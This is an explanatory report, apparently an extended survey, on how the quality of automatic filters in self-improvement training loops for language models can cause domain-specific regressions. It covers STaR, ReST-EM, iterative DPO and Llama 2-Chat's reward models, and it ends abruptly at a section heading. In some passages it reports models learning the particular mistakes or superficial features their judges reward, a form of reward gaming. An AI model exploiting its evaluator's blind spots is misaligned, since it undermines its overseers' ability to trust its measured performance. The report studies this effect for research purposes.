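# Filter Quality in Self-Improvement Loops and Regressions in Particular Domains

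## How a model is trained on its own filtered outputs

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on text that the model wrote itself. The model answers a large set of prompts, an automatic check discards or marks down the answers that look bad, and further training makes the remaining answers more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. Developers use such loops because expert-written training data is slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without people labelling or correcting data along the way and in which each round builds on the one before. Under this definition, a test suite or a second model may still do the checking.

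In this report, "filter" means the automatic check, which researchers also call a verifier, reward model or judge, and "generator" means the model when it produces answers. A domain is a group of tasks whose results people report together, such as mathematics or factual questions. A filter can be accurate in one domain and poor in another, and the average score may then rise while the model loses skills it had before training. A regression is a loss of this kind that is real and not measurement noise.

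### The loop, step by step

Each round starts with a set of prompts, often the same set every time. The generator samples several answers to each prompt, eight in some experiments and a hundred in others. Sampling is partly random so that the answers differ and the filter can choose between them. The filter gives every answer a score, which may be a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 10, or a number with no fixed scale. A selection rule then uses the scores to build the training data, for example by keeping every accepted answer or by pairing the best answer with the worst. Training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the selected answers, and the new model generates the answers for the next round.

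In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat selection and training as separate steps, which is useful because they can fail separately. Selection changes the mix of answers, and they call the difference in accuracy between the filtered and unfiltered mixes the generation-verification gap. Training then teaches the model to reproduce the filtered mix, but imperfectly, so the model gains at least the gap minus a copying error.

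The filter is this procedure's only source of information about whether an answer is correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) treats this as the central fact about such loops, since nothing else in the loop distinguishes a wrong answer that the filter accepts from a correct one.

### Two ways of updating the model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simpler update. It keeps the accepted answers and trains on them as if a person had written them. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that maximise

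E[ V(x, y) · log πθ(y | x) ]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the generator, V(x, y) is 1 if the filter accepts the answer and 0 if not, πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to y as an answer to x, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. A rejected answer contributes nothing, so the training does not push the model away from it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish an offline version, which samples once from a fixed model, from an online version, which always samples from the current one. A loop with rounds sits between the two.

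In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They first fine-tuned models on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 new solutions per problem. They dropped any solution with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept only one when several used the same list of equations. They then trained the original pre-trained model on the remaining solutions and the human-written ones together. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 35.9% with the human-written solutions alone.

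Direct preference optimization, or DPO, also makes use of the rejected answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · log( πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, and E is now the average over all pairs in the training set. As before, πθ is the model in training. The reference model πref is a frozen copy, usually of the model before this training began. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the positive constant β keeps the model closer to the reference.

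At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for both answers, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight. Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, training can also lower it by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

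Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that the probability of the correct solutions in their pairs fell during training with plain DPO. They added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. After one round, Llama-2-70B-Chat reached 73.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.8% under plain DPO.

Their work is also a clear example of iterative DPO. In each round, the current model generated 30 solutions per problem. The researchers checked these against an answer key and formed ten pairs per problem, with a right solution as y⁺ and a wrong one as y⁻. The current model was both the starting point for training and the reference. Accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. Because the reference changes every round, the loss ties each model only to its immediate predecessor, so later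 models can drift far from the original.

When there is no answer key, a common method is to score the answers with a reward model trained on preference comparisons. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses this method, sampling eight answers per prompt and pairing the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. This rule produces a pair even when all eight answers are wrong. The repeated sampling and scoring also make iterative DPO compute-intensive, as *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) points out. This tempts developers to use a filter that needs less compute.

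### Kinds of filter

An answer-key filter compares a solution's final answer with a known correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics hardly ever accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14% of correct ones, mostly over notation and format. On general science questions, the same kind of checker accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers. Checking only the final answer also misses errors in the reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution with the step 9 × 5 = 50 that still ends on the correct answer, 45. An answer-key filter keeps this solution, and the model trains on the incorrect step.

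For code, the usual filter is a test suite, which runs the program and accepts it if the tests pass. The typical error here is accepting a wrong program, since it can fail in a case that no test covers. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, but a proof establishes only the statement as a person or model formalized it. *JURY-RL* (2026) measured a complete pipeline of this kind on its training questions and found that 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were correct, and that it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers.

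Reward models and model judges can score almost anything, including essays and advice, so developers use them where no answer key exists. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But they warn against inferring from a filter's type which error it will make more often. One mathematics reward model in their review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

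Majority voting and self-judgment both filter outputs without an outside source. Majority voting samples many answers to the same question and treats the most common one as correct, so it fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. In self-judgment, the generator grades its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers and found that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions when these were their own or a related model's. Checking the work of an unrelated model gave better results.

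### What one round of filtering does

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no filter in a given domain. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the filter accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a share p of the generator's answers is correct. Then correct and accepted answers make up p·TPR of the total, wrong and accepted ones make up (1 − p)·FPR, and the share of correct answers after filtering is

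p′ = p·TPR / ( p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR )

Subtracting p from both sides and tidying up gives

p′ − p = p·(1 − p)·(TPR − FPR) / ( p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR )

For p strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right is positive except possibly TPR − FPR. So filtering raises the share of correct answers when TPR exceeds FPR, leaves it unchanged when they are equal, and lowers it when FPR is larger. The difference TPR − FPR is the filter's net discrimination, known in statistics as Youden's index. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) proves the equivalent result that a checker beats unfiltered sampling if and only if its accuracies on good and bad answers add up to more than 1.

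A high TPR alone therefore proves little. The following invented numbers illustrate this for a model that trains on two domains with one filter.

| Domain | Correct before | TPR | FPR | Share accepted | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.857 |
| Factual questions | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.675 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.55 | | | | 0.766 |

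The average improves by more than 21 points, which hides the loss on factual questions. The badly filtered domain also dominates the training set. With equal numbers of prompts and samples, factual questions supply 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.42), or 66%, of the accepted answers, because the filter accepts nearly every answer in that domain. They also supply about 82% of the accepted wrong answers. A team that audited the filter on both domains pooled would find a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.37 and would probably be satisfied.

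The same filter looks worse under iterative DPO. This comparison assumes that the filter judges each answer independently at the rates in the table, and covers pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which it accepts one and rejects the other. In mathematics, the correct answer is preferred in 99% of such pairs. On factual questions, the filter has a 0.08 probability of accepting only the correct answer (0.80 × 0.10) and a 0.18 probability of accepting only the wrong one (0.90 × 0.20). When it accepts just one of the two, the wrong answer is therefore preferred about 69% of the time.

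*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when one keeps sampling until the filter accepts an answer, the chance of ending up with a correct answer rises towards p′ with the number of draws but cannot exceed it. Lu and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction, a gain of p′ − p, on 144 pairings of solver and checker. The prediction tracked the measured gain from resampling, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

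In an experiment from *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote complete small video games, and a strict filter kept only those that launched without errors. A laxer check, which ignored script errors, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although only 73 of them launched cleanly, so its net discrimination measured against the strict check was close to zero. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on data that passed the strict filter raised the rate of clean launches on unfamiliar types of game from 8.8% to 13.6%. Training on the same amount of data that passed the lax check left the rate at 8.6%. These results for the trained model are what one would expect from the formula.

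In their programming experiments, they fixed the number of self-written solutions and varied the share that was correct. The model's gain on new problems was roughly proportional to that share: 7.39 percentage points with all solutions correct, 3.59 with half, and 1.89 with a quarter. Even data that was three-quarters wrong, mixed with human-written solutions, did not push the model below its starting point. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical result for a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited filtered data. The classifier ends up perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR), and perfectly wrong if it is above. Being below that threshold is equivalent to more than half of the kept labels being correct. The factual questions in the table, at 67.5%, would meet this condition. Language models have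 more than two possible answers and limited data, so the result does not rule out a regression in them, but it does mean that a fall in p′ is a warning of a regression rather than proof of one.

Net discrimination also determines only the direction of the change. When p is 0.5, a filter that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones yields data that is all correct, while one that accepts all correct answers and 70% of wrong ones yields data that is 59% correct. Both have a net discrimination of 0.3. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the first filter is much better if there are enough samples to fill the training set. Zhou and colleagues withheld three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem from the training set while keeping its size constant, and found no measurable drop in performance. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong solutions lowered performance by 1.58 points.

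False rejections do more harm when the training method pushes the model away from rejected answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such method, reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The analysis predicts that accuracy rises when net discrimination is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. In training runs on Python tasks with artificial noise, accuracy changed direction at the predicted point.

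All of this depends on how the filter's false positive rate (FPR) is measured. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test set must consist of the generator's own mistakes, since a filter can be very good at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The rates can also shift as the generator changes from round to round.

### Four routes to a regression

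When a model gets worse in some domain after such training, the filter may have rewarded errors there, as it did for the factual questions in the table, where FPR exceeds TPR. This is most likely where wrong answers tend to be more fluent or confident than correct ones, or where the judge tends to make the same errors as the generator. Hand-labelling a sample of the generator's answers in that domain and computing the two rates will reveal the problem. A model can still get worse when net discrimination is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a model below its starting point, while judges at 92% or more improved it. On a balanced set of answers, 81% accuracy would mean a net discrimination of about 0.6, which should be ample. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to produce the particular mistakes its judge accepted.

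A filter can also select for style rather than quality in a domain. TPR and FPR are then about equal and the share of correct answers hardly changes, but the accepted answers still differ systematically from the rejected ones, perhaps in length or layout, and training amplifies the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that a model judge of video games raised its art score by a factor of 1.8 when real images replaced coloured rectangles, with the game's code unchanged. Randomly chosen images raised the score as much as relevant ones. In preference training, answers often become longer. *AIPO* (2024) suggests that DPO on self-generated pairs can also make them less informative. A sign of this problem is that kept and discarded answers differ in length or format but not in correctness.

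A model may get worse in a domain because the training prompts don't cover it. All of a model's skills share one set of parameters, so training on mathematics can damage its knowledge of biology. Even a perfect filter can't prevent this, because there are no biology answers to filter. Such forgetting can be hard to distinguish from the effects of filter error. Gupta and Joshi report that a small Llama model fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a school science test outside its training task, after training against a noisy checker with no correction for the noise. The drop could have come from the missing domain, the faulty checker or both, and the final score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A second run with the same prompts and a noise-free checker could help separate the two effects.

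Finally, outputs can lose diversity even when the filter judges every one correctly. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the correct solution method that is most probable at the start eventually crowds out the other correct methods. Yuan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 were distinct, compared with 5.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on these solutions brought no gain (54.5% against 54.6%).

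The damage shows in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, but may not show in pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. When Zhou and colleagues trained on programs that were valid code but failed their tests, pass@8 dropped by 3.16 points while pass@1 did not change. That experiment used a bad filter, so a drop in pass@k indicates a loss of coverage but not its cause.

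## Filtering with known answers in mathematics, code and commonsense questions

An answer key is the closest thing to an exact filter that most self-improvement loops have. If a model gets worse after training on outputs filtered with one, filter error is an unlikely cause. Forgetting, lost diversity or a change in how the model presents its answers is more likely. Researchers have run such loops since 2022, and some of the resulting models got worse at some tasks.

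### STaR and lucky guesses

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt containing ten worked examples. For each question, the model wrote a short rationale and then an answer. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned on them, restarting from the original GPT-J in each round. Training only on these rationales teaches the model nothing about questions it can't yet answer, so they added a step called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and left the hint out of the training example.

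On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, the loop raised accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8%, or to 72.5% with rationalization. GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 60.0%. On GSM8K the loop reached only 10.7%, but this was still higher than the 5.8% from fine-tuning on answers alone.

The filter checks the answer but not the rationale, and a guess among five options is right 20% of the time. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose sound reasoning always leads to the right answer and unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time. An accuracy of 36.6% then means that the model reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions, and that about 43% of the rationales kept in the first round were unsound. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple shortcuts, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, can raise the success rate without reasoning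 to about 30%. At that rate, 74% of the kept rationales would be unsound.

One example of a faulty rationale with a correct answer comes from a question about where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel has run home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, produced more correct answers with faulty rationales and consistently worse models. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsensical. At the normal temperature, the damage seems to have been limited. Crowdworkers compared rationales on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's higher.

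Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number or a program, but a model can still reach a correct answer by a poor method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used it to train models on two problems that each have a single best solution, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Scores rose, but often because training had reinforced superficial heuristics. In a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, cited in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), supervising each step substantially reduced reasoning errors that remained under answer-only training. A later audit, described in its own section, reran STaR and followed individual problems through training.

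### ReST-EM and the second round on code

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems with an answer key, and 64 on APPS, a set of introductory programming tasks with unit tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and started each round of fine-tuning from the original model. They left out rationalization because in early trials it had produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

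The largest model gained 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Accuracy on MATH kept rising slightly with extra rounds, to 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so the benefit did not come only from more data. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test.

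Accuracy on the training problems kept rising meanwhile, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS has 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. Leaky unit tests, covered in a later section, could produce the same pattern, because a wrong program that passes its tests also counts as a success in training. The evidence here doesn't show which explanation is right.

In a variant of the loop, each round continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting from the original. This variant did about as well as the version with restarts on APPS, but substantially worse on HumanEval. Both versions used the same kind of tests to select data, so the difference probably reflects how far the parameters had drifted from the original model rather than the filter.

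ReST-EM is also evidence that a loop with a good filter need not cause broad damage. The fine-tuned models showed no major drop on any of the 23 reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard. Pass@k improved on MATH and APPS at every k tested, although the gain over the original model was usually largest at k = 1.

### Using the wrong answers too

Fine-tuning on correct solutions can also make wrong ones more likely, because the two share much of their wording. Pang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, and it is one reason to train on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. Their iterative DPO loop also raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 77.8% to 86.7% in three rounds. Most questions there have four options, so a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time. The number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because more and more questions had no wrong answers left to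 pair. On GSM8K, they raised the sampling temperature in later rounds, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

On MATH, accuracy regressed in one case even though the filter was correct. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone raised accuracy from 12.5% to 16.8%. Plain DPO starting from that model then lowered it to 10.5%, which is worse than before any training. Every pair had been labelled using an answer key, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop. Adding the fine-tuning term that had helped on GSM8K prevented this loss, and accuracy reached 17.7% after one round and 20.8% after three. These figures all come from the task each model trained on, so they don't measure changes in its other skills.

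### Three models, four datasets

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) examined more than the accuracy scores of such loops. They used three models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and four datasets: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the researchers checked them against the known answers.

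They compared three training schemes: iterative supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning, iterative DPO, and alternating between the two. Each round continued from the previous round's model, unlike in STaR and ReST-EM. The table gives the percent test accuracy of the first fine-tuned model and of the best later round under each scheme. The "sampled" column gives the first model's average accuracy over many random samples.

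| Model | Dataset | Sampled | First model | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CommonsenseQA | 82.8 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| | GSM8K | 39.8 | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| | MATH | 16.7 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| | MBPP | 53.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 87.5 | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| | GSM8K | 62.7 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
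| | MATH | 14.3 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| | MBPP | 62.9 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 82.5 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| | GSM8K | 80.2 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| | MATH | 28.1 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| | MBPP | 54.5 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Every scheme improved accuracy on every dataset in its best round. The gains levelled off after four or five rounds, and accuracy sometimes then slipped a little. Choosing the best round by its test score inflates all of these numbers, and some of the gains on MBPP are too small to mean much, since 0.6 points is three problems out of 500. Llama-2-7B's 12-point gain on GSM8K is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

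Wu and colleagues suggest a preliminary rule for choosing a scheme: DPO or alternation works best when the sampled accuracy is above 50%, and iterative SFT works best below that. Their own table includes an exception. Mistral-7B did best on MATH with alternation, although its sampled accuracy was only 14.3%.

### Were the newly solved problems new?

To find out what the models had learned, they collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first model missed when both decoded greedily, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They then let the first model try these problems again with up to 64 random samples each, and its pass@k came close to 100%. These results are for Mistral-7B. They conclude that the loop had mainly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce.

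This argument is weak for CommonsenseQA. Random guessing among five options would hit the right one at least once in 64 tries with a probability above 99.999%, so a high pass@k there shows almost nothing about ability. The argument is much stronger for GSM8K, where answers are numbers and chance successes are rarer. Even so, a model that solves a problem on the first attempt is more useful than one that needs dozens of attempts and a way to recognise the right answer. But the result does undermine the inference that a higher score means harder problems have become solvable.

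It also fits how the loop works, because a problem for which the model writes no correct solution adds nothing to the training data.

### How diversity falls under a correct filter

Wu and colleagues measured diversity across 50 samples per problem by counting distinct word sequences, using a separate language model to compare the meanings of answers, and, for mathematics, counting distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds under every training scheme. They fell within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones, so the loss of wrong answers does not fully explain the decline. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more diversity of meaning than iterative SFT.

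A correct filter doesn't explain this by itself, because it treats all correct solutions alike. If a model uses one valid method three times as often as another, filtering keeps the ratio at three to one. But the sampling settings can change that ratio. The study used a temperature of 0.75, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.75, or 4/3, and then rescales the probabilities, favouring tokens that were already likely. The study's sampler also dropped the least likely tokens once the others covered 95% of the probability.

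If one token decides between two valid methods and training reproduces the sampled mix exactly, a model that starts with a 75/25 split produces samples split 81/19 in the first round, 88/12 in the second and 93/7 in the third. In the fourth round the common method would have 97% of the probability, so the 95% cutoff removes the rarer one. Real training copies the samples less exactly and involves many tokens, and DPO adds effects of its own, but the example shows that repetition alone can eliminate a correct method even when the filter makes no mistakes.

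A model can write fewer kinds of solution to each problem while solving more problems at least once, which may reconcile the study's loss of diversity with the rise in pass@k in ReST-EM. ReST-EM also capped the number of solutions per problem, restarted from the original model and ran for only a few rounds, all of which might preserve variety. The high pass@k that Wu and colleagues report is for the first model, so it does not show whether coverage shrank in later models.

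### From grade-school problems to algebra

They then tested the models trained on GSM8K on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell markedly over the rounds with iterative SFT and with alternation, but rose with iterative DPO. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems widened under all three schemes, and they argue that DPO's gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones.

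The fall under iterative SFT is a regression on problems that were never graded with the answer key. The claim about DPO is less secure, because a wider gap doesn't establish a loss on hard problems. The gap is the difference in accuracy between levels 1 and 5, divided by the accuracy at level 1. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 10% to 11% on level 5, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.78, although the model had improved on both.

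A larger model, Llama-2-70B, behaved differently. Its accuracy on MATH rose when the researchers trained it on GSM8K with the alternating scheme. They conjecture that transfer improves with scale, but they had also switched to a training method that changes only a small set of added parameters, which alone could have reduced forgetting.

### Transfer to law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested transfer over a much wider range. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by reinforcement learning three times, once each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code and general knowledge. They used answer keys or unit tests to set the reward. They checked 100 training examples by hand and found the reward correct 94% of the time in mathematics, 99% in code and 97% in general knowledge.

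The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. Most of its code scores rose, including from 47.4% to 51.4% on MBPP, but its score on a finance test fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Errors in the mathematics checker are unlikely to explain the loss in finance. The model trained on general knowledge scored even lower on the finance test, at 41.4%, although its average reward rose 71% during training. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the form of the reasoning, because mathematics and code share a step-by-step structure, whereas knowledge questions vary too much for practice on some to help with others.

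They also compared 18 publicly available models with the versions their developers had trained them from. On average, the trained models scored 2.9 points higher within their training domains and 3.2 points lower outside them, where 12 of the 18 lost accuracy. A few extreme cases influence these averages. One model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on a test of whether statements about a table are true. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read, rather than lost knowledge.

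The detailed results also show that averages can hide large changes on individual tests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained an average of 1.4 points outside mathematics after mathematics training, but this included a rise from 20.1% to 53.5% on a medical test and a fall from 56.1% to 39.5% on MBPP. In a longer run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose by 4.7 points even though the MATH-500 score fell from 84.2% to 72.8%. The score was already low after half an epoch, and the main run had reached 87.1%, so a change in scoring is as plausible as a real loss.

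### Evidence from 2026

In a later paper, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute the more pessimistic reading. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with an answer-key reward. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on a mathematics test and from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, although the training prompts contained almost no programming. Pass@k on recent competition problems improved for every k up to 32. In their error analysis, most of the gain on the mathematics test came from better reasoning and little from better formatting.

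The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that mathematics training helped with code. Yin and colleagues' model scored 43.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, both before and after mathematics training, which resembles the weak transfer to knowledge questions in the earlier study. Yin and colleagues also started with a model that had more to gain, because it had not yet been through instruction training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model was already a specialised reasoner. They did not test law, medicine or finance, where the earlier study found losses.

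A control in the same study suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the subject. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics solutions from an outside dataset lowered the mathematics score to 65.8% and the GPQA score to 10.1%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a score this far below that again suggests unreadable or missing answers. Because the solutions came from an outside source, the control shows the effect of mismatched style more than it tests self-improvement.

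Other results are also mixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) estimates guaranteed accuracy for models that specialise in mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. When tested outside their training domain, the models improved on the base model in nine of twelve cases. Training on mathematics transferred best to other domains, but mathematics gained least from training on them, and its worst result came from training on database queries. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), reinforcement learning with exact checkers improved results in every mathematical domain tested and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55% to 65%. Fine-tuning on examples had already raised it from 13% to 55%, partly because the model learned the expected answer format.

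By contrast, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, lost 7% on a perception test after training only on reasoning rewards. Training with a correct filter can therefore cause forgetting, but does not always do so. The outcome seems to depend on the starting model, the training method and how much the domains differ.

Another limit of answer keys is that they measure only whether an answer is correct. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics-trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 4.3 to 29.9. Training the same starting model on chat prompts with a learned reward model raised the score to 61.2 and nearly matched the answer key's gains in mathematics.

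## Filtering with a learned preference score in Llama 2-Chat

For poems, advice and other outputs with no answer key, the usual filter is a reward model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-improvement loop with this filter at Meta, which produced five successive versions of the chatbot Llama 2-Chat. The chatbot's scores rose from round to round, but the third version had become worse at writing rhyming verse. Because this was a production system, the case is realistic but lacks the controls needed to identify the cause.

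### Two reward models

Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different variants of the model, and chose the better one. They also marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two aims can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Each reward model started as a copy of a chat model, with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. This way the reward model knows what the chat model knows, and is less likely to favour invented facts. Training minimised the loss

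L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. The margin m is larger when the annotator marked a clear preference, which pushes the two scores further apart.

### Accuracy by domain

Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often a reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percent accuracy, split by how clear the annotator's preference was.

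| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

The safety model was only 6.2 points better than guessing on helpfulness. The helpfulness model's accuracy dropped much less outside its own domain, perhaps because half of its training data came from safety comparisons and public datasets, while only 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

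On clear-cut pairs, accuracy was about 90% or more on the safety test, but only 80.7% on helpfulness. On near-ties, it was at most about 55%. Some of these errors come from the annotators, who also disagreed more often about similar answers. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear-cut pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. This is less reassuring in a loop, because one model's answers to the same prompt are often similar. Helpfulness also covers many skills, and they report no separate accuracy for poetry.

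### Choosing the best of K samples

In each round, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote K answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer. They also trained the smaller models on the largest model's answers, so a flaw in the selection could spread to models of every size. The first four versions used only this method, and the fifth added reinforcement learning.

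To estimate roughly how much this selection improves quality, suppose that quality and score both follow a bell curve across the answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The score then ranks a random pair of answers correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The highest-scoring of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 1.54·ρ standard deviations above the mean in quality.

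An accuracy of 63.2% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.40 and a quality gain of 0.62 standard deviations. At 56.2%, the gain is 0.30, and at 50% it is zero. Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators, who can be wrong, so these figures probably understate how good the reward models were. Still, a reward model with respectable average accuracy may not improve a particular skill at all. If it can't distinguish good poems from bad ones, for example, choosing its highest-scored poem out of ten is no better than choosing one at random.

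### The loss of rhyme in version 3

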